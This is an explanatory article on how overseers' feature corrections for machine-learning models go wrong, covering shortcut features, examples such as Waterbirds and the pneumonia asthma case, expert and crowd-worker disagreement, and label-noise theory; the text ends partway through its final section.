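# What goes wrong when overseers mislabel which features a model may use

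## What a feature correction is and the two ways it can be wrong

A feature correction is an instruction for a machine-learning model to use, or stop using, a particular feature of its input. A feature can be almost anything that varies from one input to the next, such as a patch of pixels, a word in an email, a laboratory value or the length of an answer. Training leads a model to use whatever features predict the labels in its examples, including some that stop predicting them once the model is deployed. An overseer, who may be a domain expert, a crowd worker, a developer or another AI model, therefore decides which features are acceptable. Overseers can be mistaken, and a model that follows a mistaken correction may end up worse than one that was never corrected.

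A well-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs for testing image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that scored well on categories such as "car" and "horse". They computed heatmaps, which divide the model's output score among the pixels of an image. For some horse pictures, the score came mostly from the lower left corner, which held a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag lowered the "horse" score considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". An overseer who saw this would tell the model to ignore the tag.

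The same researchers tuned a neural network on the same photographs, and its output hardly changed when they removed the tag. A misleading feature can therefore be in the data without a given model relying on it. But some neural networks do rely on such features. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a widely used network, VGG16, that predicts the class "carton" partly from Chinese-character watermarks in ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. *Mark My Words* (2023) cites Li and colleagues, who found that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images lowered model performance by 10.6% on average.

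Researchers also plant such features on purpose, so that they know in advance which feature is misleading. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. An uncorrected model reached 99.9% accuracy in training and 78.9% on the test, compared with 98.8% for a model that had never been given images with the squares.

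### Relevant features, shortcuts and the worst group

A relevant feature, such as the shape of the horse, is one whose link to the correct answer holds wherever people will use the model. Many papers call such features "core" or "causal". A shortcut, such as the source tag, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. Research papers usually call it a "spurious feature". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world.

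Average accuracy can almost completely hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model does worst on, usually one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

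The gap is possible because the groups with mismatched backgrounds are small. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. When Alavi repeated the exercise in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the network correctly classified 99.7% of landbirds on land but 74.1% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, was 98.0%. Worst-group accuracy can reveal this gap only if someone has already thought to group the images by background.

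Much of this literature calls a shortcut a "confounder", which is not what the word means in statistics. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, use it for an image region that correlates with the class without being a causal factor in it. Ikram (2019), in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, gives the statistical meaning, in simple terms, as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of people who carry cigarette lighters, who have more strokes because smoking leads to both. An epidemiologist would call smoking the confounder and include it in the analysis, whereas a machine-learning researcher would call the lighter the confounder and try to stop the model from using it. Even within statistics, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*,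 found no agreed formal definition. They compared six candidates, and only one had both of the properties that users of the word take for granted.

### Four forms of correction

A correction has no effect until a procedure, called a revision method, changes the model accordingly, for instance by penalising reliance on certain pixels during training. Different methods take different kinds of instruction, and overseers give these instructions in four main forms.

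In image work, the standard correction is a mask, which marks a region of one input that the model should ignore or, in some methods, attend to. A mask can be too small and leave part of the shortcut exposed, too large and cover part of the object, or in the wrong place. Friedrich and colleagues tested two kinds of faulty mask on the digits. The incomplete mask covered only the top half of the grey square, and the arbitrary mask was a small rectangle that touched neither the square nor the digit. Neither mask covered the digit, so they did not test what happens when an overseer forbids something relevant.

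An overseer can also judge a feature for all inputs at once. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows its user how much each word counts toward each category and lets the user raise or lower a word's weight directly. This is efficient, but a single mistake can affect many inputs. If a user wrongly rules that "baseball" has no bearing on whether a message is personal, the sorter handles every message containing that word differently, whereas a badly drawn mask affects the training signal from only one picture.

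The third form is a label for the subgroup an example belongs to, such as "waterbird, land background". It can be wrong in two ways. Someone may put a picture in the wrong group, which matters most where groups are tiny. Six misplaced pictures, for example, would be more than a tenth of the waterbirds on land. Or the overseer may have chosen the wrong attribute to group by. Sagawa and colleagues note that prior knowledge of misleading correlations enters through the choice of groups, so the overseer judges the feature when choosing the groups, and assigning pictures to them only applies that judgment.

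Finally, an overseer can correct the value of a named concept in one example. Some models first predict concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict the species. The overseer might change "black wing" to "brown wing" for one photograph. If the wing was black, the record is now false, but the overseer has not said whether the model may use wing colour.

Giving a feature the wrong value is therefore a different error from mislabeling whether the model may use it, though both arrive as "human feedback" and both can damage a model. Teso and colleagues likewise list adjusting a model's encodings and adjusting its attributions (how much each input or concept counts) as separate kinds of feedback.

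Hospital data provide a real example of a wrong value. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) plotted a model's estimate of the risk of dying from pneumonia against heart rate, and the curve looked odd. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals recorded zero for anyone whose rate was normal or unmeasured. Heart rate is a reasonable feature for such a model to use, but the recorded values were wrong. An overseer who mistook the odd curve for a shortcut and deleted heart rate would have responded to a wrong value by setting a wrong permission.

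### The two errors

The table lists the possibilities for permissions. The rows show the truth about a feature, the columns show what the overseer does about it, and the examples come from the horse classifier.

| | Overseer leaves the feature in use | Overseer forbids the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant feature** (the horse's shape) | Correct | Error: a wrongly forbidden feature |
| **Shortcut** (the source tag) | Error: a missed shortcut | Correct |

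A feature is wrongly forbidden only if somebody marks it, whereas a shortcut is usually missed because nobody looked at it, and less often because the overseer looked and approved it. Friedrich and colleagues found an example in photographs of skin lesions. They set out to correct for a coloured patch next to some lesions, but heatmaps of a corrected model then showed it relying on dark corners in the images, which no one had marked. An instruction to use a shortcut belongs in the same cell of the table as a missed shortcut, because in both cases the feature isn't marked as a shortcut.

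Reliability is the probability that an overseer judges a feature correctly. Coverage is the set of shortcuts that the corrections address. An overseer can be highly reliable on every feature they are asked about and still leave coverage poor, because reliability doesn't account for shortcuts they were never asked to judge.

### The truth depends on the use

Which row of the table a feature belongs in depends on the model's purpose, not just on the data. The standard example is the pneumonia work that Caruana and colleagues describe. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

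The pattern was real. Asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A model used to predict deaths under existing practice should reflect this pattern, but a model used to decide whom to admit must not, because acting on its prediction would deny asthma patients the hospital treatment without which they are at much higher risk.

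The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of ranking quality (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The project still chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although the researchers could repair the asthma problem in a neural network, they could not tell what other patterns like it the network might contain.

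Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new, readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and suspected the same cause. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) wrote that the unrepaired model was correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. So if overseers forbade asthma in the insurer's model, it would be a wrongly forbidden feature, and if they left the learned pattern in the hospital's model, it would be a missed shortcut.

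Even "forbid" is an imprecise correction in the hospital's case. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deletion stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but it also discards a fact that matters for admission. The direction of the learned link is misleading, and a correction limited to "use" or "do not use" cannot specify that.

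Researchers rarely settle such questions with a formal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12, or 4%, relied on a causal definition of "spurious". The rest appealed to one or more practical standards, if they gave any:

| Standard for an acceptable correlation | Share of papers |
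|---|---|
| It generalises to unseen data | 44% |
| It is relevant to the task | 36% |
| It does no social or ethical harm | 28% |
| A human would use it for the same task | 18% |

These standards can conflict, and none of them is the same as causation. Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, even though brightness does not cause tides and the phase of the moon drives both. Brightness would count as a relevant feature under the definition above as long as the correlation held wherever people used the model. Bell and Wang also observe that papers seldom say under which new conditions a correlation has to hold. No correlation holds under all conditions, so an overseer cannot determine whether a feature is relevant without knowing the model's intended use.

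### Why training data cannot settle the verdict

Training data can't always replace an overseer in deciding which features a model should use, because several rules may fit the data equally well. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Three rules fit those images equally well: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. Nothing in the images marked shape as the intended rule. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

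Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, turn this into an exact result. Take a label and two features, each either 0 or 1, and pool data from two equally large sources, such as two hospitals. The pooled data look like this:

| Which features match the label | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only feature A | 11.25% |
| Only feature B | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, A matches the label 75% of the time and B 85% of the time. Two different processes could produce these numbers. In the first, A is the stable feature. It determines the label with 75% reliability everywhere, while B merely follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one hospital and 90% in the other. In the second, B is stable at 85% everywhere, and A matches the label 80% of the time in one hospital and 70% in the other. The averages and every entry in the table are the same in both cases. More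 data would not help, because both processes generate the same distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that for data of this kind, there is always another process that generates the same distribution with different stable features.

Alavi gives a simple proof of how this limits accuracy. The inputs on which the two features disagree and the stable one matches the label are the same in both worlds, but have opposite labels. Any classifier's accuracies on them in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so a model that gets 90% in one world gets 10% in the other.

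An experiment by Lin and colleagues with coloured handwritten digits supports this. In one dataset the digit's shape was the stable feature and colour the shortcut, and in a second dataset the roles were reversed. At test time the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, a method for inferring the missing source labels from a first, biased model, scored 67.2% when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1% in the same two cases. Each method did well where its built-in bias happened to suit the data. A method given the true source labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

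Source labels help because they let us split the pooled data by hospital and see that one feature matches the label equally often in both, while the other does not. This works only if the shortcut's match rate varies between sources. If B had matched the label 85% of the time in both hospitals, splitting the data would not have helped. Other outside information can also work, such as the time or place of each observation, or an experiment that changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Often the outside information is what an overseer knows about the task.

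The same result makes it harder to check the overseer, because a fall in ordinary test accuracy after a correction is not evidence that the correction was wrong. In the example with A and B, forbidding B lowers the best achievable accuracy on the pooled data from 85% to 75%, whether B is a shortcut or the stable feature.

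## How often overseers misjudge features

With real data, researchers usually can't measure an overseer's reliability directly, because they don't know which features are truly relevant. Instead, they mostly measure agreement by asking several people the same question and comparing their answers. If two people give opposite verdicts on the same feature for the same use of a model, one of them is wrong, and in a three-to-two vote at least two of the five are. But if the vote is unanimous, all five could be right or all five could be wrong.

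Much of the evidence on expert disagreement is about ordinary labels, such as a diagnosis, a severity grade or a preference between two answers. It shows how much trained people differ on the same case, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree about which features a model may use.

### Experts labelling cases

A study from intensive care shows that disagreement among experts can carry over into models. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used 60 patient records that 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each graded from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record held six measurements, including heart rate, blood oxygen and the dose of adrenaline. The consultants' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.383, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect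 agreement.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset. The models agreed even less, with a kappa of 0.236. Pairwise kappa averaged 0.255 and ranged from -0.01 (no better than chance) to 0.48.

The models also weighted the six measurements differently, although nobody had asked the consultants about features. People who label cases therefore influence which features a model uses without issuing a correction. It is unclear how much of the variation reflects medical judgment, because with only 60 cases a few arbitrary grades can shift the weights.

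Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. Two consultants graded so consistently that models could reproduce their grades well, yet one gave the middle grade to 3.3% of records and the other to 36.7%. The kappa between their two models was only 0.27. Pooling everyone's grades did not help. A model trained on the majority grade of all the consultants scored an F1 of 0.254 on the outside data, while one trained on the majority grade of only the most consistent consultants scored 0.438 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms).

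Pathologists disagree too, even when they work from tissue samples. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight experts reviewed 792 suspicious skin lesions from German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They had the most difficulty with the 73 non-invasive melanomas, agreeing unanimously on only 10. This disagreement is a reason for caution about majority votes, which give the same verdict whether the experts are unanimous or narrowly divided.

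### Clinicians naming the signs behind a diagnosis

Dermatology has some of the most direct measurements of feature judgments, because dermatologists have an established vocabulary for the signs that support a diagnosis. In *DermX* (Jalaboi, Faye and colleagues, 2022), eight dermatologists diagnosed 554 photographs covering six skin conditions, then marked the signs that explained each diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

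The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the reference diagnoses with an average F1 of 0.87. Their agreement with each other on the signs was lower, with an average F1 of 0.63, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because only the first uses a reference. The 0.63 also overstates agreement, because it covers only the ten signs that the researchers kept for training. They dropped rare signs and those with agreement below 0.30, such as macules (small flat spots) at 0.12 and nodules at 0.17.

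| Sign | Agreement that it supports the diagnosis (F1) | Agreement on its outline (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Plaque (broad raised area) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Pustule | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Papule (small bump) | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Scar | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Sun damage | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Average of all ten signs | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two columns often differ. Dermatologists largely agreed on when pustules mattered but drew them in different places, partly because small things are hard to outline. The opposite was true of sun damage. An overseer may therefore be fairly reliable when judging a feature as a whole but unreliable when drawing a mask, or the reverse.

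Some disagreement about signs follows from disagreement about the disease. For one photograph of seborrheic dermatitis, one dermatologist diagnosed it correctly and cited plaque. Two others diagnosed acne and cited pustules, and one of them also cited papules and open comedones (blackheads). The dermatologists always made the diagnosis before marking signs, so they may have chosen the signs partly to justify it. Simple models that received only the marked signs predicted the diagnosis with an F1 of up to 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the image models, but the marks may have reflected the dermatologists' conclusions as well as the evidence.

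Jalaboi and colleagues combined eight dermatologists' opinions into one training label by counting a sign as relevant if at least one dermatologist with the correct diagnosis had marked it. This rule keeps a relevant sign even when the other seven overlook it, but it also includes an irrelevant sign if just one of those dermatologists marks it by mistake.

A larger study found less agreement. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which clinicians classified magnified images of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles and justified each answer by choosing signs from a fixed list. Across 5,165 pairs of clinicians who had judged the same image, the average overlap between their chosen signs was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no signs in common and 1 means identical choices. The median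 was close to zero, so about half the pairs had almost no signs in common.

The 72% figure is not an error rate for clinicians' choice of signs. The list had separate signs for melanomas and moles, so two clinicians who disagreed on the diagnosis would naturally choose different signs. Clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was only 66.2%. Also, a clinician who cites an irregular pattern but leaves out blood vessels has not said that the model must ignore blood vessels.

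Two clinicians can cite entirely different signs and both be right. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined four public datasets into 20,411 records annotated with 48 clinical signs. They removed signs step by step and found that the full set was partly redundant for sorting skin conditions into nine broad groups. Low overlap between clinicians' reasons is therefore weaker evidence of error than opposite answers about whether a model may use a feature.

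Clinicians have to see a sign before they can judge whether it is relevant, and how well they see it depends partly on the instrument. In *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, 20 raters from 12 countries scored how visible structures were in 61 lesions, photographed with different handheld magnifiers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimated chance of a high visibility rating was 60.5% with the best device and 13.9% with the worst, so an overseer with a poor image may not see a feature well enough to judge it.

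Agreement can be higher than this. In *Influence of Atopic Dermatitis on the Dermoscopic Phenotype of Positive Patch Test*, raters looked for selected signs in skin reactions to allergy tests, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. It was highest for simple signs such as even redness. This study also measured only whether people saw a sign, not whether a model should use it.

Annotators also disagree more on some cases than on others. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, found that agreement between people's outlines of a lesion was associated with whether the lesion was malignant (p < 0.001). They could also predict the level of agreement from the image alone, with an average error of 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding random errors to masks therefore doesn't fully simulate bad masks,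 because real masks contain errors that depend on what the model is meant to predict.

### Crowd workers and the main-object rule

Crowd workers have judged far more features than clinicians have. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) covered 232 categories from the ImageNet photograph collection and, for each, the five internal features that contributed most to an image classifier's prediction. An internal feature is a unit in the network that responds to a visual pattern, such as fur or rippling water. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the five images that activated each feature most, with heatmaps and altered copies that exaggerated the pattern. They also saw a definition of the category and three example photographs.

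Five workers then said whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as a shortcut if most of them chose either of the last two. By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 features (13.8%) were shortcuts, and 93 of the 232 categories had at least one.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the exercise to ImageNet's other 768 categories, where workers marked 468 of 3,840 features (12.2%) as shortcuts. (The paper gives a combined total of 630, two more than the sum of the counts.) The 137 workers received 10 cents a task and earned about $8 an hour on average, which implies roughly 45 seconds per task.

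These percentages measure how often workers ruled features out, not how often they were wrong to do so. Both projects also report a figure of about 95%, which comes from a second task in which workers checked whether a feature's heatmaps highlighted the same visual pattern across many images. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the workers' first judgments, since people can agree that a heatmap shows water and still be wrong about whether the model may use water.

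The bigger problem is Singla and Feizi's rule, which defines a relevant feature as one that is always part of the object and a shortcut as one that only tends to appear with it. The rule is easy to apply and often gives a sensible answer. For example, fingers frequently appear in photographs of sticking plasters, but a plaster in its box is still a plaster. However, the rule depends only on where a feature is, so it can't establish whether the feature's link to the correct answer will hold in use.

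Whether a feature lies on the object itself doesn't settle whether a model should use it. For three categories (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), workers rejected all five features. A space bar is a plain strip of plastic that people recognise largely by the keys around it. If a model will only ever see space bars on keyboards, the neighbouring keys are a dependable clue, and forbidding them would leave it with little useful information. Surroundings can also matter in medical diagnosis. Jalaboi and colleagues point out that in actinic keratosis, a condition caused by sun damage, the skin around a lesion matters as much for the diagnosis as the lesion itself. Chanda and colleagues, however, treat the surrounding skin as uninformative for telling melanomas from moles.

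The main-object rule can also lead workers to approve shortcuts that are part of the object. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lists "pink velvet" and "black minivan" among the features that mislead an ImageNet classifier. The colour is part of the velvet or minivan, so a worker following the rule would have to accept it. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may not work for signals with no particular location, such as race or gender.

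The procedure rightly judges each feature separately for each category. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an internal feature that responds to flowers is relevant for recognising a daisy but a shortcut for recognising a monarch butterfly. Water is likewise a shortcut for otters but not for lakeshores. An overseer who applied one label to "flowers" or "water" across the whole model would be wrong about some categories either way.

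### Non-experts describing a model's errors

While Salient ImageNet asked people to classify patterns that a program had already picked out, *Clarify* tested whether people could find the problem themselves. Lee and colleagues recruited 26 non-experts and showed them photographs from one category at a time, with a model's correct classifications on one side and its errors on the other. Participants completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." The tool then sorted the images by how closely they matched the phrase and displayed a score for how well it separated errors from successes, so that participants could try again. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset.

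One of the datasets was Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background. For about seven in ten participants, the phrase that scored best in the tool named some part of the background, such as "forest" or "water". The other phrases included "ducks", "wings" and a complaint about motion blur. Wings are part of the bird, so an instruction to ignore them would wrongly forbid a relevant feature.

The other dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and the task was to recognise blond hair. The known shortcut is gender. About half of the best-scoring phrases name it, mostly with the single word "men", and nearly all the others describe a shade of hair, such as "darker blonde". The participants who described hair had correctly identified where the model fails, since it did misclassify people with dark blond or bleached hair. But hair colour is the relevant feature in this task, so the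 model should not stop using it.

*Clarify* treats shortcuts and difficult subgroups the same way. It splits the training images by whether they match the phrase, then retrains the model's last layer to improve on whichever group it handles worse. This is meant to make the model insensitive to the difference between the groups. It is gentler than deleting a feature, and it can help even when the phrase describes a difficult subgroup rather than a shortcut. A stricter method that made the model ignore "darker blonde" could do real damage.

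On average the corrections helped. Retraining on each participant's best phrase raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.4% for an ordinary model to an average of 69.8%, and on CelebA from 31.1% to 83.6%. Results on Waterbirds varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points and a top score of 82.5%. These averages are optimistic because Lee and colleagues chose each person's best phrase by its worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels.

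The authors also used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 problems, which they present both as hard subgroups and as "spurious features". The list shows how easily even experts confuse the two. It includes "tea cup" for the category "cup" and "shaggy dog" for "briard", a breed of shaggy dog.

### People judging variables in a table

Overseers disagree about which features to use even in tabular data, where each feature has a name and nobody has to interpret a heatmap. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams had to decide which other variables to take into account, and they used 21 different combinations. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost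 three times the odds (2.93). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

The teams also used different statistical methods, so their choice of variables explains only part of that range. Choosing control variables is a different task from deciding what a predictive model may use, although both require a view of how the variables are related. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences, so it is doubtful that a more senior overseer would settle such a question.

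Analysts give precise instructions, but people without their training often don't. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked participants to help train a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000. Twelve participants saw a bar chart of how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had counted toward each prediction, and they could comment on it. They left 258 comments, 45% of which contained too little information to use.

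In the largest group of usable comments (81), participants asked for a larger or smaller weight, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In another 28, they asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse a feature's direction. In smaller groups, they compared features or pointed out that one mattered only in combination with another. One participant observed that weekly hours were less important in farming and fishing. A revision method that accepts only "use" or "do not use" would have to discard or distort most of these comments.

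Comments on weights were typically about a single feature, and only one participant mentioned a feature that the chart did not show. Such feedback will rarely uncover a shortcut that the explanation leaves out. In another condition, participants saw predictions without explanations and commented mostly on occupation, which was often not the feature that most influenced the model's predictions.

Some comments are also ambiguous in a way that matters for permissions. A participant who writes "not sure why females would be rated negatively" may mean that the pattern is false, or that it is true of the data but unfair to use. Bell and Wang found both of these standards, among others, in machine-learning papers.

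The feedback contained useful information, since participants rated the model's explanations higher when its prediction was correct than when it was wrong. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing explanations improved the labels of participants who knew the task well but worsened the labels of those who did not. The second group became more likely to accept a wrong prediction. This evidence is only suggestive, because each condition had 12 people and the result was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05).

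### AI systems as overseers

An AI overseer can review every feature of a model cheaply, but checking its verdicts raises the same problem as checking a person's. Chanda and colleagues used annotations from 14 dermatologists to train a system to name the signs behind its own diagnoses. The system's chosen signs overlapped with those of clinicians by 0.27 on average, close to the 0.28 overlap between clinicians. This is human-level agreement, but that level is low because clinicians mostly chose different signs from one another. The overlap was 0.46 when the system and the clinician both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed a mole.

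The DermX model had an F1 of 0.77 for identifying signs and the dermatologists had 0.64, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The researchers scored the model against a list of every sign that at least one dermatologist had marked, and scored the dermatologists against each other. The model may have scored higher because the list was an easier standard.

Lee and colleagues compared human and automated judgments more directly by running Bias-to-Text, a program that proposes keywords for a model's weak points, on several ImageNet categories where they had already found problems by hand. Its top suggestions often described the object itself, such as "goat" for "bighorn", a wild sheep. The model was right on 45.2% of the images flagged as difficult using these keywords and 21.1% of those flagged using the human descriptions, so the program had found milder problems. Retraining with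 the keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the first set, to 44.3%, while retraining with the human descriptions raised accuracy on the second set to 28.7%. The comparison favours people because it used categories where a person had already found problems. Lee and colleagues also cite a report that another program, DOMINO, offered "mammoth" as a description of errors in a bird classifier.

These programs are several years old and much less capable than today's vision-language models, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how often a current AI overseer would be wrong. Another risk does not depend on capability. Wang and colleagues suggest automating the crowd's work by having a program outline the main object and flag any feature whose heatmap falls mostly outside it. Such a program would apply the main-object rule more consistently than people do. But it would also wrongly flag the keys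 around the space bar every time, and a second copy of the program would make the same mistake.

### Why overseers get features wrong

Sylolypavan and colleagues list four sources of inconsistent labels: poor information, insufficient expertise, slips, and subjective judgment. All four also affect judgments about features, but overseers of features face further difficulties. The first is that they may be tempted to judge a feature by how it looks. A watermark seems irrelevant in a photograph of a horse, while a skin lesion seems relevant to a diagnosis. Appearance is often a good guide, but an overseer can't tell from it whether a correlation will last.

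Convincing explanations can strengthen this tendency. When Chanda and colleagues added explanations to their system's diagnoses, clinicians' trust in the system rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. But their accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

An overseer may also judge the wrong feature because the explanation is unclear or unfaithful to the model. Singla and Feizi show a heatmap that covers both a cougar and some wires. Only the images that exaggerate the feature reveal that it responds to the wires. A worker who saw just the heatmap could reasonably approve "cougar" and leave a shortcut in place. Chanda and colleagues describe the same hazard in medicine, where a highlighted region may contain both a genuine sign and a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. A dermatologist who finds the genuine sign will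 tend to assume that the model used it.

Other errors come from facts missing from the data. Jalaboi and colleagues dropped three diseases from their study because dermatologists had difficulty diagnosing them from photographs without the patient's history. Similarly, the asthma column in the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues studied does not show why patients with asthma did so well.

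Overseers often have to judge a feature without knowing what the model is for. The Salient ImageNet workers received a definition of each object, but the task as described did not tell them where the classifier would be used. A worker who imagined a program for sorting ordinary holiday photographs, where water is a good clue to a duck, would be right to accept water as a feature, while one who imagined a program that must recognise ducks anywhere would be right to reject it.

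Several of these causes affect all of a model's overseers at once, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If five workers see the same misleading heatmap and follow the same rule, adding five more will make the result more stable but not more accurate. Researchers can also all miss the same shortcut. The shortcut they usually studied in CelebA was gender, but Wang and colleagues found internal features that responded to faces instead of hair. The images that activated these features most strongly appeared to show people of a single race. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model might also be associating brown skin with brown hair, a shortcut that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported in the dataset.

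## Measuring reliability before using the corrections

Research on label noise (wrong labels in training data) shows that a model can learn the right rule from partly wrong labels if the errors are random. Overseers' verdicts on which features a model may use rarely meet that condition, so anyone who plans to act on them should first find out how often they are wrong and whether the errors have a common cause.

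### Random errors in labels

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied learning when each label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from luggage searches that sometimes give the wrong result. The official considers a finite list of rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded results.

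This works because every wrong rule disagrees with the labels more often than the right one. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the right rule disagrees with that share, and a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees with η + d(1 − 2η). With 10% of labels flipped, a rule that is wrong about 5% of travellers disagrees with 14% of the labels, compared with 10% for the right rule. With 40% flipped, the figures are 41% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1, and in Angluin and Laird's bound the official then needs 16 times as many examples to be sure of seeing it. The labels contain no information only when half of them are flipped.

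Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, instead change the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Their method allows the two classes to have different flip rates. Let a be the share of true positives that carry a negative label, and b the share of true negatives that carry a positive one. For a given prediction, let L₊ be the ordinary loss if the label is positive and L₋ the ordinary loss if it is negative. The corrected losses are:

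- for a positive label: [(1 − b) × L₊ − a × L₋] / (1 − a − b)
- for a negative label: [(1 − a) × L₋ − b × L₊] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose that a = 0.2, b = 0.1, L₊ = 0.2 and L₋ = 1.6. The corrected losses are then −0.2 and 1.8. A true positive has a positive label 80% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.2, the same as with a clean label. For a true negative, the average is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 1.6, which also matches the loss with a clean label. Without the correction, the true positive would have an average loss of 0.48.

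The correction is right only on average, and dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies chance variation in the data by a factor of about 1.4 in this example, and by 5 if both flip rates are 40%. Even so, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy on synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted. The formula also requires knowing the flip rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes as the bottleneck for using such methods in practice.

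### Why a verdict on a feature is different

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A rule that is wrong on 5% of cases differs from the right rule on 500 examples, and the labels match the right rule on about 450 of those. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 5,000 and 4,500, and the risk of choosing the wrong rule is even smaller.

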